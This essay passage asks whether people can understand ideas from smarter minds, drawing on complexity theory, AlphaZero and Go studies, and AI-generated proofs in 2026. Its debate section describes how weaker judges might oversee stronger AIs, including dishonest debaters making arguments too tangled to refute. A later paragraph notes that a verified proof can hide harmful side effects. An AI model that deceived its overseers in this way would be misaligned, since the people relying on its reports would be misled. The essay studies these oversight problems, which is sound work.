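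The universality argument also proves too much if we ignore how much time and memory a computation needs. Aaronson points out that if no conversation exceeds some enormous but finite length, a finite table could list every possible conversation, with a good reply to each. A finite automaton, which has no notebook, could in principle use this table to hold any conversation a person can, although the table would not fit in the observable universe. The difference between machines with and without a notebook therefore disappears for tasks of limited size. Egan could answer that the automaton needs new parts while a person needs only blank paper, but somebody would still have to write the smarter mind's program on that paper.

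The mathematician could also, in principle, have found the proof without help. If it is 1,000 symbols long and written in 0s and 1s, she could write out all 2^1000 strings of that length and check each one. Reading one string takes her about 17 minutes, so the universe would not last long enough for her to read them all. Nobody would say this made her able to discover the theorem. The example still gives Egan some support, because a person may be able to check in an afternoon a proof she could never have found in practice.

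Practical limits matter in Searle's story too. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) argues that if his rulebook is a table, it grows exponentially with the length of the questions, so no person could use it. Philosophy Now's *Arguing with the Chinese Room* adds that the room could never answer nearly as fast as a native speaker. Searle could dismiss both points because his argument needs only an imaginary room, but Egan can't dismiss them as easily because his claim is about what people could come to understand.

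Aaronson suggests that time may be part of what we mean by knowing something. On this account, a person knows Spanish if they have a method in their head for answering a great many questions in a reasonable time. By this standard, someone who needs 32 million years to reply to a greeting does not know Spanish. The same fact can also be easy to produce in answer to one question and hard in answer to another. Many people can work out that 43 × 37 is 1,591, since it is 40² − 3², but few could quickly say which two primes multiply to give 1,591.

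"Reasonable" has no sharp boundary. A student who spends an hour on a line that her professor reads in a minute may understand it just as well. But a life of eighty years has only about 2.5 billion seconds, and no one person can finish work that takes much longer than that. Mathematicians have kept some projects going for centuries, but only because each generation passed on a shorter version of what it had learned. If nobody can shorten the work, saying that it is "possible in principle" means only that the steps could be carried out with pencil and paper, not that a human could understand them.

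### Hard problems do not keep minds close together

Complexity limits smarter minds too. For example, if solving a problem requires trying a set of items in every possible order, a mind a million times faster than ours may be able to handle only a few more items than we can. Some writers have concluded that superhuman AI would achieve little more than people do.

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern replies that such limits usually apply to the worst case and to exact answers, and people often don't need to solve the worst case or find an exact answer. For the traveling salesman problem, researchers have found the shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05 percent of the best possible. Small advantages can also add up. Gwern calculates that the best chess program of 2016 would have scored about 94 percent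 against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, which implies that it would have won about 99.8 percent of five-game matches.

So a mind could be far more able than ours without solving any hard problem exactly. It would need only better shortcuts, which people might be able to learn. Gwern is more skeptical about what notebooks can do. He writes that an ant with billions of years and galaxies full of notebooks could perhaps understand human civilization, but the understanding would be in the notebooks, and somebody would have to set the ant up to use them. People are better placed than the ant because they invented notebooks, but by his reasoning, if a person only copied symbols, the understanding would still be in the notebooks.

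### Naming part of an idea

Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, explain how a mind can be universal and still be unable to form a particular idea. They reply to Fodor, who argued that people never really learn new concepts, because they must already be able to express a concept to test a guess about what it means.

They agree that a universal mind with unlimited resources can already express every computable concept, so it cannot gain expressive power. But real minds have limited resources. In their example, a mind that can combine at most five symbols at a time cannot directly express an idea that needs six, even though its basic operations are enough to build that idea.

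Suppose a mind can hold only five symbols at once, and the symbols are the family words *father*, *mother*, *brother*, *sister*, *son* and *daughter*. It can't hold "my father's brother's daughter's mother's brother's son," which takes six. But if it learns to call a father's brother's daughter an "ada" and a mother's brother's son a "bem," it can think of the same person as "my ada's bem," which takes two symbols and leaves room for three more.

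The two names change which ideas fit into one thought, although they add no basic operation. With six words, the mind can form 9,330 strings of up to five words. With eight, it can form 37,448, though some of these are the same relationship written in two ways. Rule and Piantadosi count this as real learning, because the mind can now think something it could not think before. Fodor knew about limits of this kind but thought they had no theoretical interest.

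The example partly supports Deutsch, because we can name the parts of any expression like this one, however long. But an ada and a bem are easy to understand on their own, and the parts of a smarter mind's idea, like other chunks, might not be. The learner also has to choose the halves before seeing the whole, unless a teacher chooses them.

Rule and Piantadosi also argue that human minds are universal, because people learn universal systems, some with fewer than two dozen rules, and can reason about how these systems behave. They say this involves more than following rules mechanically, and that people can analyze "effectively any computation." Their evidence does not establish this. The man in Searle's Chinese room follows rules without understanding Chinese, and reasoning about a few simple programs does not show that people can make sense of every program.

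### Can a notebook supply what a mind lacks?

Shane Legg's 2006 paper *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* proves a theorem that seems to set a limit that extra time cannot remove. A program outputs an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, and a predictor guesses each digit from the ones before it. The predictor has learned the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions.

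Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must itself have a complexity of at least *n*, minus a constant that does not depend on *n*. He allowed the predictor unlimited time, memory and data, so the result does not depend on speed.

Every predictor fails on some row of 0s and 1s that is about as complex as the predictor itself. To prove this, we can build a row in which each digit is the opposite of what the predictor guesses. Suppose a predictor first guesses 0 and after that always guesses that the last digit will repeat. The opposite row is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. A child could continue it, but this predictor gets every digit wrong. The program for the opposite row is the predictor's own program plus a short instruction to reverse each guess, so the row is hardly more complex than the predictor. Only a more complex predictor can therefore learn every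 row of that complexity.

A notebook helps the predictor only if the right information is already written in it, because the predictor already has unlimited memory. Legg showed that a simple routine can learn every row of complexity up to *n* if it is given one number, the count of programs of up to *n* bits that write endless rows. The routine runs all programs of up to *n* bits side by side until that many have written enough digits, then copies one that matches the row so far. If *n* is 2,000, the number has about 600 digits and fits on half a page.

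But no short program can work out this number for large *n*, because that program and the routine would together make a simple predictor, which the theorem rules out. Legg also proved that, within any fixed system of axioms, there is a level above which nobody can prove that a particular predictor is this powerful. He put that level at around 1,000 bits. So a person with the half page could not have derived the number and could not prove that it worked. She would eventually predict each row perfectly but might have no idea why it continued as it did.

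Another of Legg's results makes the theorem less worrying. One simple predictor can learn every row whose program, from some point on, writes the *n*th digit in fewer than 2^*n* steps. The rows that need a complex predictor are therefore so slow to compute that no real mind, however clever, could get far with them. For rows that a smarter mind could produce, the obstacle is again the amount of computation. To guess the next digit after seeing 50, the simple predictor must run about two million billion programs for about two million billion steps each.

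A reader can learn things from a good textbook that she could have found for herself only by searching through an impossible number of alternatives. Unlike the half page, the textbook usually also contains reasons that she can check.

### Testing for understanding

A test of whether the mathematician understands the smarter mind's proof should not assume the answer. Banning paper would rule out Egan's view in advance, while letting her keep the smarter mind's whole program would guarantee a result in his favor, because she could use it to pass any written exam. Aaronson raises a similar difficulty when he asks why a measure of human ability should allow pencil and paper but not a computer. A reasonable compromise is to take away the program, let her keep her own notes if they are much shorter than the program, and require her to answer within a few weeks.

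Someone might object that this is like taking the notebook away from Otto, the man with memory loss in a thought experiment by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Otto writes down what he needs to remember and uses the notebook as his memory. But Otto understands what he has written, while Searle's man understands his instructions but not what the symbols mean.

Answering new questions is the easiest test for a simulation to pass. Turing's paper machine can reply to a chess position that nobody has ever seen, and the person following its instructions does not need to know what chess is. Without the instructions, she can answer only if she has learned something from using them.

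Spotting errors is harder. Suppose somebody changes one instruction so that the paper machine gives away its queen whenever it can. A chess player will see that something is wrong, but a person who only follows instructions will carry on. But a computer that understands nothing can still find a line of a proof that breaks a formal rule. It takes more understanding to notice that every line is valid but the definition at the start does not describe what the author meant.

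Applying the idea elsewhere is harder still. If knights and bishops swapped moves, the paper machine would keep following the old rules, while a good player would adapt in a few minutes. The child who understood the pigeon problem can also learn to see that two people in London must have the same number of hairs on their heads, because there are more Londoners than hairs on any head. The person who spent 32 million years trying arrangements could only approach the London problem by trying arrangements again.

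Unlike a chess program, a simulation of an entire smarter mind could pass all of these tests. It would notice the bad instruction and adapt to the new rules, but the person carrying out the simulation might not know it had done either, so she has to take the tests without it. If she can check every line of the proof but cannot say what would go wrong if one of its assumptions were dropped, she has followed the proof without understanding it, as the man in the room follows his rulebook.

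## What people have learned from machines that outperform them

Computer programs now play chess and Go better than any person, and in 2026 they began to prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so the mathematician's situation is no longer entirely imaginary. In a few cases, people have tried to learn from a stronger system, and others have recorded the results.

### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

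AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract new ideas from it and teach them to people. AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers, which people can't read directly as ideas, and the program then searches through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues took positions in which the search had rated one line of play clearly better than another, and looked for a pattern in the numbers that separated the higher-rated lines from the lower-rated ones. They treated each such pattern as a possible concept, and the positions that matched it best as examples of it.

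Schut and colleagues then applied two filters. The novelty filter kept a concept only if it fit the numbers from AlphaZero's own games better than those from human games. The teachability filter tested whether the concept helped a weaker player. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that usually chose the wrong move in the example positions, trained it on some of them, and kept the concept only if that version then did well on the rest. The teachability filter alone removed about 98 percent of the candidates.

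The four grandmasters in the human study were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to Lichess' *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*. Each solved a set of puzzles built from the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to similar puzzles, and then solved a new set. One grandmaster's score rose from 0 to 42 percent, and the others' rose from 33 to 58 percent, from 25 to 42 and from 38 to 44. Each set had only 12 or 16 puzzles, so the smallest gain is a single puzzle. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to this kind of puzzle. In the journal version, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) stress how small the study was and call it a proof of concept.

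The grandmasters applied what they had learned to positions they had not seen, which Searle's man in the room could not do without his rulebook. But Schut and colleagues had kept only concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn. Most of the candidates they discarded were probably numerical artifacts that represented no idea. If AlphaZero also had an idea that only a player of its own strength could use, the weaker version would have failed to learn it, and the filter would have removed it too. So the study shows that people can learn some of what a stronger player knows, but it could not have found any part they can't learn.

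Research on another chess network suggests how far a strong player's concepts may be from ours. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) tested whether they could detect human concepts, such as control of the center, in the network's layers of processing. They detected them with up to 85 percent accuracy in the early layers, but only 50 to 65 percent in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's strength. Whatever replaces the human concepts may be hard for people to learn or only unfamiliar.

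### Go after AlphaGo

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to rate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals had made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play had hardly changed for decades, but it rose soon after AlphaGo's victory. Players also made more moves that nobody had tried before in the same position, and these new moves tended to be good.

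Go teachers used to tell students not to invade a corner early, because the opponent gets a strong wall of stones facing the center in return. Programs routinely invaded early. Professionals copied them and came to think the wall was worth less than they had believed.

Copying probably explains part of the improvement. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues (2025) studied about 750,000 professional moves from around the time strong Go programs became public, and found the gains were largest early in the game, where memorized moves help most. Younger players also gained more. But a Go game soon reaches a position nobody has seen before, and from there players can't rely on memorized moves alone.

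In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine beat a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games, without computer help during play. Another program had searched for weaknesses in the leading programs and found that they often fail to detect when an opponent is surrounding a large ring of their stones. Pelrine studied how to exploit this weakness until he could do it himself. A much weaker player can therefore understand something that a stronger one misses, if it is pointed out to him.

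The best professionals still lose to the best programs, but a game of Go, like one of chess, tests skill under time pressure.

### Proofs that arrived before their explanations

Mathematicians can know exactly what a theorem claims and still learn little from its proof. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that a smooth flow can break down under the equations engineers use for liquids and gases. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents had worked on the problem for 88 hours and produced a 166-page paper. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told NPR that it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the paper. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that it did not explain which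 parts were important and which were routine.

Hardly anyone thought the proof was wrong, because OpenAI had also published it in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A proof in Lean spells out every step, and a small program called the kernel checks that each one follows from the axioms and earlier steps. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken also needed a computer, to check nearly 2,000 cases in their proof that four colors are enough for any map, but people understood the plan of that proof.

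Lean cannot check whether the theorem at the top of the file is the one people care about, or whether a paper written in English describes the same proof. In October a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that OpenAI's Lean code did not match its Navier–Stokes paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code still solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, mathematicians had spent a month studying a paper whose proof Lean had not checked.

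On October 6, OpenAI announced a much larger release in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*: 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, from a model that had attempted roughly 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that only about 42 percent of the main results had Lean proofs. On October 7, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some of the unchecked proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. The quality of the writing also varied. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague found the solution to one of his favorite problems unintelligible.

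### The Riemann hypothesis

The case most like the mathematician's began on November 20, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that all the important points at which a certain function equals zero lie on a single line. It implies that the number of primes below any limit stays as close as it can to the usual estimate. Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean code but no ordinary paper.

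Verification took a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain Lean and its main mathematics library, lists four things they confirmed.

1. The library already contained a correct statement of the hypothesis, which experts had examined.
2. Alpöge's code ran without errors on dozens of people's computers.
3. The theorem it proved was exactly the one in the library.
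4. Several independent checking programs, written in different languages, accepted the proof.

Alpöge himself could not explain all of the proof. He chose the approach and steered the work toward a simpler version of the problem, but Claude supplied key steps that he had not mastered. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported his warning that his own summary of those parts "might make zero sense". In the same article, the number theorist Frank Calegari says that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things". Mathematicians had believed the hypothesis for generations and wanted a proof to show why it is true.

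Much of the difficulty came from waste in the code. Alpöge admitted that it "is full of garbage". Five days after his announcement, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version with about 300,000 lines, written to be readable, and another with about 76,000. A person reading a line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need about 16 years to read the original and less than four weeks for the shortest version.

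People have also started to explain the ideas. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo described the central argument in 15 steps, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. His full account runs to 265 pages and still lacks readable proofs of several intermediate results, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Two other accounts, both written with help from AI systems, are more than 1,000 pages long, and no independent mathematician has reviewed either in full. Holtz's *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (December 2, 2026) gives a short derivation that builds on this work but, as she acknowledges, does not derive one of the estimates it needs.

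After twelve days, mathematicians had a proof they could trust, an outline of why it works, and some steps that nobody had yet explained well. This is roughly what Egan would expect. But the learners' most useful aid was a machine that shortened the proof, and a patient person with a notebook might not have managed to shorten it in a lifetime.

### How a weaker mind can check a stronger one

The Lean kernel can check a proof without understanding it because the proof comes written out in steps. Computer scientists have also worked out how to check an answer that has no such proof, or one too long to read, by questioning whoever gives the answer. They call this an interactive proof.

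Suppose a color-blind man has two billiard balls that look identical to him, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. He puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, brings them out again and asks her whether he did. She is right every time if she can see a difference, but if there is none she has to guess, and she has about one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers he has excellent evidence for her claim that the balls differ, although he still can't see how they differ and hasn't gained the concept she used.

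In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that a checker with limited time and a coin to toss can use this kind of questioning to verify the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take longer than the age of the universe. The party answering the questions can be arbitrarily clever and may try to cheat.

*AI safety via debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) applies similar ideas to AI. Two equally capable AIs defend opposite answers to a question, and a human judge decides which has won. For example, suppose the debaters disagree about the result of a computation with 2^100 steps, a number with 31 digits. The first debater states its result and describes what the computer's memory contains halfway through. The second picks the half it says contains a mistake. The first then describes the memory at the middle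 of that half, the second picks again, and so on. After 100 rounds they are arguing about a single step, which the judge can check.

If her result is wrong, there is a mistake in at least one half every time, and an opponent who knows the correct computation can always follow it down to a false step. If her result is right and she describes the memory correctly, he has no false step to find. The judge gets the right answer after looking at about a hundred descriptions of the computer's memory. On their own, judges with limited time can settle only problems with fast solutions. If one AI gives them a written argument, they can also settle problems whose answers have short proofs. With two perfect debaters, they can settle everything in Shamir's result. (Computer scientists believe that this is a far larger set of problems, but nobody has proved it.)

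The result assumes that the debaters play perfectly, that the judge is right about the last step, and that the question divides into steps with descriptions short enough to read. Deutsch's argument also requires that hard steps can be divided, but debate requires this only for reaching the right answer, so the gardener's subtractions would be enough. It is much less clear whether questions such as "Is this plan safe?" divide in this way.

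Real debaters are not perfect either. Beth Barnes and Christiano (2020) described dishonest arguments so long and tangled that the honest debater knows there must be a mistake but can't find it. In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a form of debate in which the honest side needs only moderate computation, even if the dishonest side has vastly more. A 2025 version handles some tangled arguments, provided that small errors in judging individual steps do not change the final answer.

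Experiments with debate have had mixed results. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues asked people questions about stories they were not allowed to read. These judges were right 84 percent of the time after hearing two people debate the answer, and 74 percent after talking to a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters on similar questions. Human judges got 88 percent right, compared with 60 percent without help, and weaker AI judges improved from 48 to 76 percent. In both studies, the judges lacked only the text and could have answered most of the questions by reading it. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tested weaker AI judges on subjects such as mathematics and coding, where the judges had the same information as the debaters but were less capable. In these tests, which are closer to the case of people judging a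 smarter mind, debate gave little or no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

### Checking, following and foreseeing

People who depend on a more capable AI may want to check that a result is correct, understand the reasons for it, or predict what the AI will do. They may be able to do one without the others. Mathematicians checked the Riemann proof before they could understand it. A grandmaster may understand AlphaZero's winning move once she has seen the rest of the game, but she could not have predicted it. If she could predict all its moves, she would play as well as it does. Even a beginner can predict that AlphaZero will beat her, though not which moves it will play.

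This matters for AI risk because a plan can be dangerous even if humans could understand every idea in it. Suppose an AI proposes new software for running a country's power grid and supplies a proof that it will prevent blackouts. A program like Lean could confirm the proof within a day, while engineers might need a year to learn why the software works. Neither would reveal what else the software might do, because the proof covers only the statement that somebody chose to prove, and nobody knows how to write "this will not harm us" in a form that a computer can check. As a related precaution, the people who verified the Riemann proof ran their checking programs on a copy that could not execute any code, in case the original files held a valid proof but also did something malicious when opened.

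Most decisions do not come with a formal proof. If an AI recommends a drug or an investment, people have to rely on experiments, the AI's past record or arguments they can follow. Experiments and past records are of limited use for a plan that can be used only once.

### Has anyone met a concept that humans cannot grasp?

None of these cases shows a concept that people are unable to learn. The 2026 proofs are hard to read partly because AI systems wrote them badly and companies published them in a hurry. Tony Zador, who says he is not a mathematician, argues in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, Claude needed no new kind of mathematics and succeeded by searching very widely. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a 900-page draft proof of the hypothesis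 without AI, and that mathematicians are still checking it. If his draft is correct, proving the theorem did not require a superhuman mind.

But the lack of a case is only weak evidence that no such concepts exist. Mathematicians have had the Riemann proof for weeks and the other results for months, while they often need years to absorb a major proof by a person. People had posed the most famous of these problems in terms they already understood, so the results could hardly have started from a concept nobody can grasp. The models that solved these problems also learned from human writing and may have picked up mostly human concepts.

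AlphaZero learned without human games, so it is a better place to look for evidence. But the grandmasters saw only concepts that a weaker program had managed to learn. If they were shown the other 98 percent of the candidate concepts and failed to learn one, it would be hard to tell whether it was too difficult for them or wasn't a real concept.
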